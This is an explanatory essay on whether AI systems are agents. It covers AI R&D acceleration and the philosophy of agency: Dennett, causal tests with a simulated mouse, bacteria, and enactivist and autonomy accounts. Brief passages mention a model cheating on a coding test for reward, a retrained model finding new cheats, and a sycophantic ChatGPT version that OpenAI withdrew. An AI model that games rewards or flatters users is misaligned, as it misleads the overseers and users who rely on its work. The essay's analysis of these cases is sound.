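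They could still matter if the auditors get real access, and METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence. After seeing internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have known that. But METR had no power to slow anything down, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

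Of these limits, only law can bind a company and its domestic rivals at once. Some laboratory leaders have asked for it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation a few days later. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves. American federal law therefore looks unlikely to limit autonomy soon, although a worse incident could change that quickly.

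The boldest forecasts assume that none of these limits holds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi takes METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help, may be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation and adds that the laboratories could choose to stop or others could stop them. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in that conclusion. Even without such obstacles, a company could decide to keep its researchers in charge.

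OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is more modest, because the company intends that system to work under human supervision. Meeting the target still requires OpenAI to keep training agents that use tools, which it paused in September. Forecasts that people will delegate more routine coding are much more likely to come true. Such delegation needs no new permission from a government or a safety team, and it would still be allowed under a rule that kept people in charge of deciding what to research.

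## A thermostat, a simulated mouse and the test of changed consequences

The laboratories' figures show how much work their agents do with little supervision, but not whether the agents have goals. Philosophers who want to know what having a goal requires often start with something much simpler, such as a thermostat. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. You can predict what it will do by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes its sensor. It also works for years without supervision. Most people would still hesitate to call it an agent, but it is hard to say what it lacks.

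### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. He set out the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and developed it in *True Believers* (1981), where he compares it with two other stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does with a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes the thing will work as designed, and so expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time whether it contains springs or chips.

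Someone who takes the intentional stance toward something treats it as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires if the beliefs are true. For example, a chess player can predict that a computer will not take a knight if it would lose a rook a few moves later, though few players could predict this from the computer's circuits.

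An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it works for everything. A lectern stays where it is, as a rational agent would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett replies that this description gives us no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, however, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

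The thermostat is somewhere between the two. A householder may find it useful to think about what the thermostat wants, but an engineer doesn't need to. Dennett holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way, so he counts the thermostat as a believer, but only as a "degenerate" case. It has no concept of heat. The same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor and switch.

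Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. Engineers give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to infer that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also learns to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the device to control anything except the temperature of a room, and there is more reason to say that its internal states are about that temperature. Dennett adds that such a device would respond to a changed environment by changing its own state. On his account, the original thermostat lacks these richer connections to its surroundings, and nobody can identify which addition turns it into an agent.

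*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a sharper distinction, which it calls the unity condition. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers all of those behaviours and nothing else. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat has only one way of warming a room, and one mechanism explains every instance of it, so attributing a desire to the thermostat adds nothing to the explanation. This seems a good reason to treat a mouse differently from a thermostat. However, the condition does not specify how many different routes to a goal are enough, and a program with a hundred separately written rules for finding food might meet it without wanting anything.

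### A mouse on the ice

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, offered a test for agency that someone could in principle carry out. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

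This is more demanding than reacting to events, which even a thermostat does. When the room cools, the thermostat's action changes from "off" to "on", but its policy of heating whenever the room is below 20 degrees stays the same. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the policy would change if turning on the heater had a different effect.

Their simplest example is a simulated mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides the opposite way. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and in the left-hand one the rest of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can move as intended and find the cheese on the right, or slip and find the cheese on the left:

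$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

If it tries to go left, the probability is

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30$$

A mouse that wants cheese should therefore go right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If both change, it should go right again.

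| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it tries to go right | Success if it tries to go left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

Under the conditions in the first row, a clockwork toy that always rolls to the right would do as well as the mouse, and nobody watching under only those conditions could tell the two apart.

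The size of the change also matters. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

so the better direction changes only when $p$ or $q$ crosses one half. If the experimenter reduces $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6, right is still better and a sensible mouse will keep going right. An experimenter who stopped there might wrongly conclude that it couldn't adapt. A system fails the test only if it keeps its policy when another would serve it better and it has had a chance to find that out.

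### How the algorithms find decisions and goals

To turn this into a general method, Kenton and colleagues use causal models, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Their models pair each object-level variable, which records what happens on one occasion, with a mechanism variable, which determines how it comes about.

| | Object-level variable | Mechanism variable |
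|---|---|---|
| The choice | Which way the mouse tries to go | The mouse's policy |
| The position | Which square it ends up in | How often it moves as intended ($p$) |
| The cheese | Whether it gets the cheese | How often the cheese is on the right ($q$) |

An experimenter can intervene on either kind. Suppose the mouse plays the same game hundreds of times and learns only from earlier rounds. Moving the cheese in a single round is an object-level intervention. The mouse can't know about it in time, so it goes right as usual and probably misses the cheese. Changing where the cheese usually is in every round is a mechanism intervention. The mouse now has time to learn, so the experimenter waits until its behaviour settles and then records its policy. Only mechanism interventions can show whether a system adapts, because a system needs some way of finding out that things have changed before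 it can adapt.

The first algorithm works out the arrows. For every pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. For the mouse, the policy responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, so an arrow runs from each of those mechanisms to the policy.

The experimenter still has to find out which the mouse cares about for its own sake, its position or the cheese. They can test this by breaking the link between the two, for example by delivering cheese at random regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to take the ice into account, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Nothing else in the model depends on the cheese, so the mouse isn't seeking it as a way of getting something else. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that represents this kind of interest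 terminal.

In a second check, the experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's choice and its position, so that the mouse ends up in a random square whatever it tries to do. If its policy no longer responds when the cheese moves, it had been responding because its choice made a difference. Something that still responded would fail this check. For example, if the mouse's ears always turned towards the smell of cheese, they would turn whether or not this helped the mouse to eat.

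The second algorithm then labels variables as decisions or goals. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a goal, which game theory calls a utility, if a terminal arrow points out of its mechanism. The result for the mouse is a diagram with one decision, one goal and a position in between, and the experimenter didn't need to assume in advance that the mouse was making decisions.

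The method can find goals that a designer has overlooked. Researchers had proposed that a content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would differ, which would change the model and, in turn, the recommender's policy. The policy therefore depends on how the recommender influences people, which the original diagram did not show.

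Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms recover the correct diagram only under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and never switch policies without a reason. Real animals and programs don't reliably do either. When two agents share exactly the same goal, such as a person and a robot helper, the second algorithm wrongly counts them as one agent.

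The proof that the algorithm labels only decisions as decisions also assumes that nothing else shows the pattern of response the algorithm looks for. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithm finds agents in any system that fits the definition, but not that the definition is right. Someone like Hattiangadi, who thinks agency requires beliefs and intentions, could accept the proof and say that it concerns adaptation rather than agency.

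### Why a thermostat fails alone and passes with its designer

Suppose an installer connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, so that switching on the "heating" cools the room. At 18 degrees the thermostat switches the air conditioner on, and it leaves it on as the room gets colder. However long this continues, the thermostat's policy doesn't change, so it is not an agent by the definition of Kenton and colleagues.

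But if the thermostat's designers had known that it would control a cooler, they would have built it to switch on when the room was too warm. The thermostat and its design process together adapt to the changed consequences, so together they pass the test.

Kenton and colleagues say much the same about reinforcement learning. Suppose engineers train a program to control the mouse while the cheese is usually on the right, then stop the training and move the cheese. Because nothing in the program can change any more, it keeps going right and succeeds 30% of the time. If the engineers retrain it with the cheese on the left, it learns to go left. In general, a system that includes the training is an agent, while a trained policy that no longer learns is not. Kenton and colleagues consider this insight important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created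 them.

But including the creation process makes the test very easy to pass. A plumber who cuts a stone to block a pipe would cut a larger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the stone together pass, yet nobody would conclude that the stone had a goal. In this case and the thermostat's, a person who was already an agent does the adapting, and the object only has a purpose.

Reinforcement learning is different because much of the adapting happens inside the machine. Engineers choose what to reward, but they don't work out which way the mouse should go and may be surprised by what the program learns. The sphex wasp has no engineer, and it fails the test as an individual because it keeps rechecking its burrow whenever someone moves its caterpillar. If moved caterpillars became a permanent hazard, natural selection might eventually produce wasps that behaved differently, although no wasp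 would have learned anything.

The larger system is often the one that matters for safety. If a laboratory blocks a method its model used to cheat on a coding test, the model may be unable to find another with its current weights. But the laboratory will normally train it again, and the retrained model may have learned another way to get the reward. A reviewer who tested only the frozen model would miss this.

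### A language model with fixed weights

A language model, like the mouse program, is a frozen policy after training. By the same reasoning, it should fail the test unless we include its training.

Yet a language model can also change what it does after reading something. Suppose a railway changes its website so that the button marked "hold" now buys the ticket at once. A script that orders the same ticket every Monday would keep pressing the button. A booking program built on a language model might read the notice about the change and look for another way to reserve a seat. It would then have changed its behavior because it learned that its action had a new consequence, without any change to its weights.

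If the mouse can count as adapting because it remembers earlier rounds, so can a language model that has the earlier rounds in the text it is reading. One could object that the model's policy hasn't changed, because it always mapped one text to one action and another text to another, just as the thermostat's policy maps 18 degrees to "on" and 22 degrees to "off". But by that standard, a person would never learn anything either, because we could describe her as a fixed rule that maps everything she has experienced to what she does next.

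The answer therefore depends on what counts as a round. Within one conversation, a model that has read about the website can adjust its policy for every later booking. In a new conversation, the model alone will repeat the old mistake, so it might fail a test that the same model would pass in a scaffold with memory. This is one reason to test the whole booking program instead of only the model inside it.

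A language model could also give the right answer for the wrong reason. If a researcher describes the mouse's game in words and says that the cheese has moved to the left, a model that has merely learned to name whichever side is mentioned with a reward would switch to left and appear to pass. The third row of the mouse table is a better test, because the cheese is usually on the right but the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, so the mouse should try to go left. The researcher could also tell the model that its choice makes no difference, and check that moving the cheese no longer has any systematic effect on its answers. Experiments would have to show whether real language models pass, and a model might do well in a game with three squares but badly on a railway website.

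### What adapting shows about beliefs

A system that adapts to one change may have been lucky. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that a system that adapts well to a great many changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, a representation of which things affect which, and how strongly.

The proof works by reading the model off the system's behaviour. A simplified mouse shows the idea. Suppose there is no ice and the mouse only has to bet on which square contains the cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9. The experimenter announces that, with probability $r$, they will put the cheese on the left regardless. The cheese is then on the right with probability $0.9(1-r)$, so a mouse that bets perfectly will switch to the left when

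$$0.9(1 - r) < 0.5$$

which happens once $r$ exceeds about 0.44. A mouse that took the original probability to be 0.8 would switch at about 0.38. The switching point therefore reveals what the mouse in effect believes about the cheese, even though nobody looked inside it. With enough different interventions, Richens and Everitt can reconstruct the whole causal structure. If the system's choices are only nearly the best, they recover an approximate version, and for small shortfalls the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

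This gives some mathematical support to Dennett's claim about richer thermostats. A system that copes with enough changes cannot be relying on a short list of reactions, and whatever it has learned does at least some of what beliefs do. This also partly answers Hattiangadi, though she could still reply that a model of causes is not a belief.

The theorem also covers less than the title suggests. It applies to choices that don't affect the environment on the way to the goal, such as labeling a photograph or betting on the cheese. It doesn't cover the mouse on the ice, which pursues its goal by changing its position, or most of what a booking program does, which also changes the environment. Richens and Everitt's theorems also don't cover changes of task, and they classify a language model's learning from its prompt as one.

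### Judging by behaviour alone

An observer can't always rearrange the world to see how a system responds. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a test that needs only a record of what the system did. It asks which of two descriptions explains the record better. Under the device description, the system follows a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. Under the agent description, it pursues a goal, though it may make mistakes. If the two are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

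$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{record} \mid \text{device})}$$

Each description spreads its probability over all the rules or goals it allows, so an explanation that needs a long, very specific rule receives little probability. Kenton and colleagues therefore describe this as a test of how much one can compress the system's behaviour by mentioning an objective.

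Orseau and colleagues tried it on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its own last move and to whatever was directly in front of it, but that still allowed about 280 trillion possible sets of reactions. An agent had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The odds below follow from the probabilities they reported.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
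|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a set of simple reactions would rarely have led there. The result for random movement means little, since both descriptions fitted it badly and the device description fitted only slightly better.

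A thermostat is on the borderline by this test, because "if it is colder than the setting, heat" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally short. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that proposes moves, is a much clearer case. It can play well without searching ahead. A full mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. Orseau and colleagues therefore think it strongly invites the intentional stance, even though it only reacts to the board.

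Kenton and colleagues would generally deny that the Go-playing network is an agent once its training has stopped. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would keep trying to surround more. The two tests give different results because Orseau and colleagues ask whether a goal explains what the network does under the conditions it was trained for, while Kenton and colleagues ask whether it would still pursue that goal if those conditions changed. The first answer is enough for someone playing Go against the network, but someone planning to use a system in unfamiliar conditions needs the second.

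Kenton and colleagues have two objections to judging from behaviour alone. The first is that when a system has very few options, there is nothing to compress. The mouse's whole policy is "go right", which is already as short as a description can be. The second is that a system might do the best thing by accident, like the rock in the pipe. The rock isn't a very good example, because "it stays where it is" is at least as short as any description that gives it a goal, so Orseau and colleagues would have little reason to call it an agent.

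The maze is a better example. The people running the experiment could make the triangle follow any path they liked, so it had no goal of its own, even when the odds favoured an agent by 98,000 to 1. The method correctly detected that a goal guided the path, but it could not show whether the goal belonged to the triangle or to the person steering it. Changing the consequences would not settle this unless the experimenter also decided whether that person was part of the system.

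### Whether the observer decides

Each of these tests requires the observer to make some choices first. In one run described by Orseau and colleagues, the triangle headed towards one balloon, then turned back and went to another. The device description of this path was far better if the observer assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, but the agent description was far better if the observer allowed an agent to change its goal occasionally. Allowing such changes seems reasonable, because people change their minds, but the result still depends on the observer's assumption.

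The causal test has the same feature. Kenton and colleagues imagine a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which a manufacturer then follows. A researcher could sensibly diagram these events in three ways, and the test would give a different result for each. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the test identifies the blueprint as the decision and accuracy as the goal. If the diagram leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out accuracy, the goal becomes making the right kind of thermometer.

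Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, built this into their definition. They describe a system at a level of abstraction, which is the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. At a given level, an agent must meet three conditions:

- It is interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- It is autonomous, meaning that it can also change its state without a stimulus. This is narrower than acting without human involvement.
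- It is adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An ordinary thermostat is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable. A modern one that learns a household's habits is harder to classify. Its owner sees it turn on the heating at six in the morning without anyone touching it, and start later at weekends after a month or so, so at the owner's level it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. The engineer who wrote its software sees a clock signal trigger the heating and a fixed formula update the schedule, so at that level every change has a stimulus and the rules stay the same.

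The same thing happens with a language model, whose users see it adapt during a conversation while its developers see fixed weights. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) answers Floridi and Sanders by separating the user's level from the designer's and distinguishing programs with a fixed table of rules from those that can modify the table. The paper examines whether designers remain responsible for a program that rewrites itself, and a user's inability to see the table hardly excuses the designer.

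*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general argument of this kind. It starts from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. It then argues that establishing each of these four properties requires a further choice, and calls the four choices together a reference frame.

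Drawing a boundary around a blind man requires deciding whether his stick is part of him. Finding the source of an action requires choosing which causes to include. Goals are just as difficult to identify, because any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever the dial setting, and that one could describe as having that goal. Whether a policy is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A policy that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in its rule for responding does.

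Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than their argument. They show that an observer has to choose, but that doesn't make every choice equally good. They leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest that one might prefer frames that predict or explain more. By that standard, assigning a goal to the broken thermostat is a poor choice, since it predicts and explains no more than knowing that the output is stuck. They also present the argument as philosophical and have not yet defined a frame mathematically.

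Agency may be relative in the way that speed is, without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Both are equally real, and anyone can check them. Similarly, once an observer has decided that the system is the thermostat alone, and that adapting means changing its policy, the thermostat fails the test for agency whatever anyone thinks of it. The comparison is limited because nobody has a rule for converting agency from one frame of reference to another, as physicists do for speed.

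Dennett gives another reason to think that the observer doesn't create the facts. He imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. They don't need the intentional stance to do this. But if they don't realise that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, they have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

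Some verdicts also hardly depend on the frame. Under almost any useful description, a person who learns that a road has closed adapts by taking another, while a rock does not adapt. Frames matter most for the cases in between, such as trained policies, learning thermostats and language models. Two people who disagree about whether a language model is an agent may be disagreeing about whether to count its training, its scaffold or only its weights, and each could be right about the system they have in mind.

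Which system to consider usually depends on the purpose of the question. A traveller who wants to know whether a booking program will cope with a new website should include the program's scaffold and memory but not next year's training. A laboratory that wants to know whether blocking one kind of cheating will lead to another should include the training. This answer won't satisfy people who think an organism, unlike a thermostat, maintains its own boundary and has its own needs, whatever an observer decides to count as part of the system.

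## A bacterium and the demand for goals of one's own

*Escherichia coli* is a gut bacterium that can swim towards sugar. Many philosophers and biologists call this agency, but some of them deny that a language model that can write a working program is an agent. They argue that the bacterium has to find food to survive, while the model loses nothing if its program doesn't run.

### How E. coli finds food

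*E. coli* swims using several thin filaments called flagella, each turned by a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a nearly straight line for about a second. Biologists call this a run. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then runs again in a new, more or less random direction.

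The cell compares how much sugar its receptors detect now with how much they detected a few seconds ago, using slow chemical changes in the receptors as a memory. If the amount is rising, the motors reverse less often and the run lasts longer, but the cell does not steer towards the sugar.

A one-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose half the runs go towards the sugar and half go away from it, and ignore the time the cell spends tumbling. Its average speed towards the sugar is then

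$$v_{\text{drift}} = v \, \frac{t_{\text{up}} - t_{\text{down}}}{t_{\text{up}} + t_{\text{down}}}$$

where $v$ is its swimming speed and $t_{\text{up}}$ and $t_{\text{down}}$ are the average lengths of runs towards and away from the sugar. If it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and those runs last 1.5 seconds and 1 second, it gains 4 micrometres a second, or about two body lengths.

The rule is hardly more complicated than a thermostat's, and an individual cell doesn't learn a better one. If the sugar became poisonous, the cell would keep swimming towards it, so Kenton and colleagues would probably not count a bacterium as an agent. People who count it as one need a reason other than its flexibility.

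### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives an influential account of that reason. It comes from the enactive tradition, which explains minds by how living things sustain themselves and deal with their surroundings. The paper reviews earlier definitions, including those of Russell and Norvig and of Franklin and Graesser, and finds that they share the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. But most of the definitions use words such as "goal" and "action" without explaining them. The paper draws three conditions from the shared idea and argues that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all three.

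Barandiaran and colleagues call one condition for agency individuality, meaning that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium does this through its metabolism, which builds the membrane that keeps the metabolism's chemicals together. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that observers can't draw every boundary, because each observer would then need another observer to mark her off, and so on without end.

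This partly answers Abel and colleagues, who think an agent's boundary always depends on a choice. A biologist still has to choose whether to study one cell or a whole colony, but the membrane holds the cell together whether or not anyone observes it.

Another condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is the source of its activity. It is hard to say exactly what this involves. The system can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind does most of the work. Statistics about what influences what don't settle it either, since a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off move in almost the same way for most of the drop. The solution that Barandiaran and colleagues chose is that an agent sometimes changes the terms on which it and its environment interact:

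$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S, E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S, E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

$S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for $S$ and $E$ have the same form. The asymmetry is in $p$, the part of $Q$ that the agent can change during some interval $T$. The diver changes $p$ when she jumps, and gravity then pulls her down. For the bacterium, $p$ could be how often it tumbles. A thermostat also changes the terms of its interaction with a room when it switches on the heating, so this condition alone doesn't exclude much.

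The remaining condition, normativity, requires that what the system does can succeed or fail by a norm the system itself generates. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, so it has no norm in this sense. Barandiaran and colleagues use five cases to show how the conditions work together.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the activity? | Follows a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
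| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that water enters by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How staying alive supplies a norm

A living cell constantly uses up energy and loses material, and it falls apart if it stops replacing them. Barandiaran and colleagues call this condition precariousness. They also quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". Sugar is good for the cell, and a chemical that dissolves its membrane is bad for it. This follows from how the cell keeps itself going, not from a designer's or observer's decision. By contrast, a thermostat that fails to keep its owner's room warm lasts just as long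 as one that succeeds.

One might object that the fact that a cell dies without sugar doesn't mean it *ought* to find sugar. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air, but few people would say it has failed when it goes out. An enactivist can reply that the flame does nothing different when the wax runs low, while a hungry bacterium can swim elsewhere. This is a good reply, but it means self-maintenance matters only in something that can also regulate what it does.

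A more awkward problem is that the table describes the bacterium's swimming as dependent on its metabolism, but only some of *E. coli*'s responses depend on its energy supply. In *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), the biochemist Julius Adler showed that it will swim towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. Its receptors detect substances that usually came with food in the past, and it responds to them whether or not they benefit it now. So for much of its swimming, the link between the goal and survival comes from its ancestors. That weakens the contrast with a machine whose goals come from its makers.

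People also do many things that don't help them survive, such as going on hunger strike. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by saying that norms can also come from psychological or cultural ways of life that sustain themselves. They add that their definition is "not restricted to living organisms", so in principle an artificial system could meet it.

### A library that talks

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the three conditions to language models such as ChatGPT. They concluded that these models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fail the asymmetry condition.

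A language model doesn't produce or maintain itself, since people build it, power it and repair its computers. It isn't clear what the individual would be. Candidates include the text it is processing, the trained network and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. The model has no norm of its own, because engineers supply the measure of error used to train it, and it won't fall apart if it does badly. It also does nothing until someone prompts it. However, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, and Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a scaffold can use this to make the model more of a source of its own activity.

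In "Transforming Agency", Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros call a large language model an "interlocutor automaton" or a "library-that-talks". They argue that its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because people with purposes wrote its training texts, but that the model itself has no concern for whether it achieves anything. They admit that whether it counts as an agent depends on one's theory of mind. Someone who thinks that having a mind means drawing inferences from representations could easily count language models as agents.

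Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is now out of date. They wrote that a model never detects its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to look, but coding agents now routinely run a program, read the error message and try again unprompted. They also cited tests of practical tasks on which agents scored far behind humans. Agents have since become much better at long practical tasks, at least in software. A model also kept no trace of what it had processed, they wrote, but scaffolds now often store notes for it.

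Their main argument holds despite this, because a program that works for a week and corrects its own errors still doesn't build or repair itself. But for the same reason, we can't infer much about what something can do from whether it is an agent by their standard.

### From basic to moral agency

Formosa and colleagues also begin with a bacterium, but then describe more demanding kinds of agency. Basic agency is the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and they think it doesn't require consciousness. Autonomous agency, or self-government, adds the capacity to set one's own goals, make genuine choices and examine one's values. A moral agent can also be responsible for what it does, which on the standard view requires it to deliberate rationally and understand moral requirements. A bear that takes campers' food is an agent but not a moral agent, so people don't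 blame it for stealing.

They deny that current AI has even basic agency, because its objectives are pre-programmed, it relies on static data, it cannot learn from experience in real time, and it has no body with which to engage with its surroundings.

Much of this argument relies on research about the ChatGPT of 2023 and 2024. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) report that most modern AI agents already have components for memory, tool use and continual adaptation. A booking program that stores a note about a missed connection and then allows more time has learned from experience. *E. coli* adjusts its receptors over a few seconds but keeps the same rule for life, so it would be odd to call the bacterium adaptable and the program rigid. "Pre-programmed" also describes a language model poorly, because engineers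 choose its training but don't write the objectives it ends up with, if it has any. The case against basic agency must then rest on the machine having no body and nothing at stake.

Formosa and colleagues give better reasons for denying autonomous agency. One concerns choice, which they illustrate with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but his options are too poor for him to direct his own life. They say that an AI system can weigh options, but by criteria that others gave it. They add that a language model can write "I respect myself" without the self-understanding that self-respect requires.

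They are more open-minded about moral agency in future systems. A machine that could weigh competing moral considerations in a wide range of new situations might count as a moral agent in a limited sense, even without consciousness. They think only a conscious being can have interests that matter morally, so such a machine might have duties to people even though people had none to it. They acknowledge that anyone who thinks moral deliberation requires consciousness will reject this.

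### Second-order desires and authentic values

The best-known account of what self-government requires is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguished wanting something from wanting to have a particular desire, which is a second-order desire. Two people addicted to the same drug might both want to take it, but one also wants to be free of that desire and hates giving in to it, while the other doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought that the reluctant addict is a person in a sense that the indifferent one isn't, because the reluctant addict cares which desires move him to act.

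Bacteria have no second-order desires. A language model can write that it would like to be less eager to please, but this would express a second-order desire only if the model already wanted to please and the wish could affect its behavior. Chai and Railton mention a version of ChatGPT that became sycophantic after a change intended to make it more agreeable. OpenAI, rather than the model, corrected this by withdrawing that version. The example illustrates that developers normally revise a model's aims, though it doesn't prove that no model could revise its own.

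Second-order desires may not be enough for self-government either. Suppose a woman's family brings her up to believe that ambition is shameful in women. She notices that she wants a promotion, disapproves of the desire and suppresses it. She has reflected and acted on her reflection, yet many philosophers would deny that she is governing herself, because the standard she applies comes from her oppression. They therefore add an authenticity condition, which requires a person's values to be her own and not the result of manipulation or oppression. They usually also add a competency condition, which covers skills such as critical reflection and attitudes such as self-trust.

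Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, since training imposes values on a system that can't critically revise them. The comparison is weak because oppression suppresses what a person would otherwise have wanted, and a model has no values before training to suppress. A newborn child doesn't have many either, yet not every upbringing is oppressive. An upbringing must be oppressive because of how it works, such as by leaving the child unable to question what she learned. If so, external training doesn't in itself prevent authenticity, and a model that had learned to question its values would be closer to having authentic ones.

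### Whether a designer's goal can be the system's own

An essay on AI consciousness that the Australian Computer Society (ACS) republished in 2026 makes the stronger claim that only living beings originate goals. It accepts that AI agents form complex and unexpected sub-goals, but says these are "literally meaningless" outside the aims people set. It compares them to a footballer's sub-goal of running past a defender, which makes no sense unless she is trying to score. Scoring is itself only moving a ball across a line unless she is playing football.

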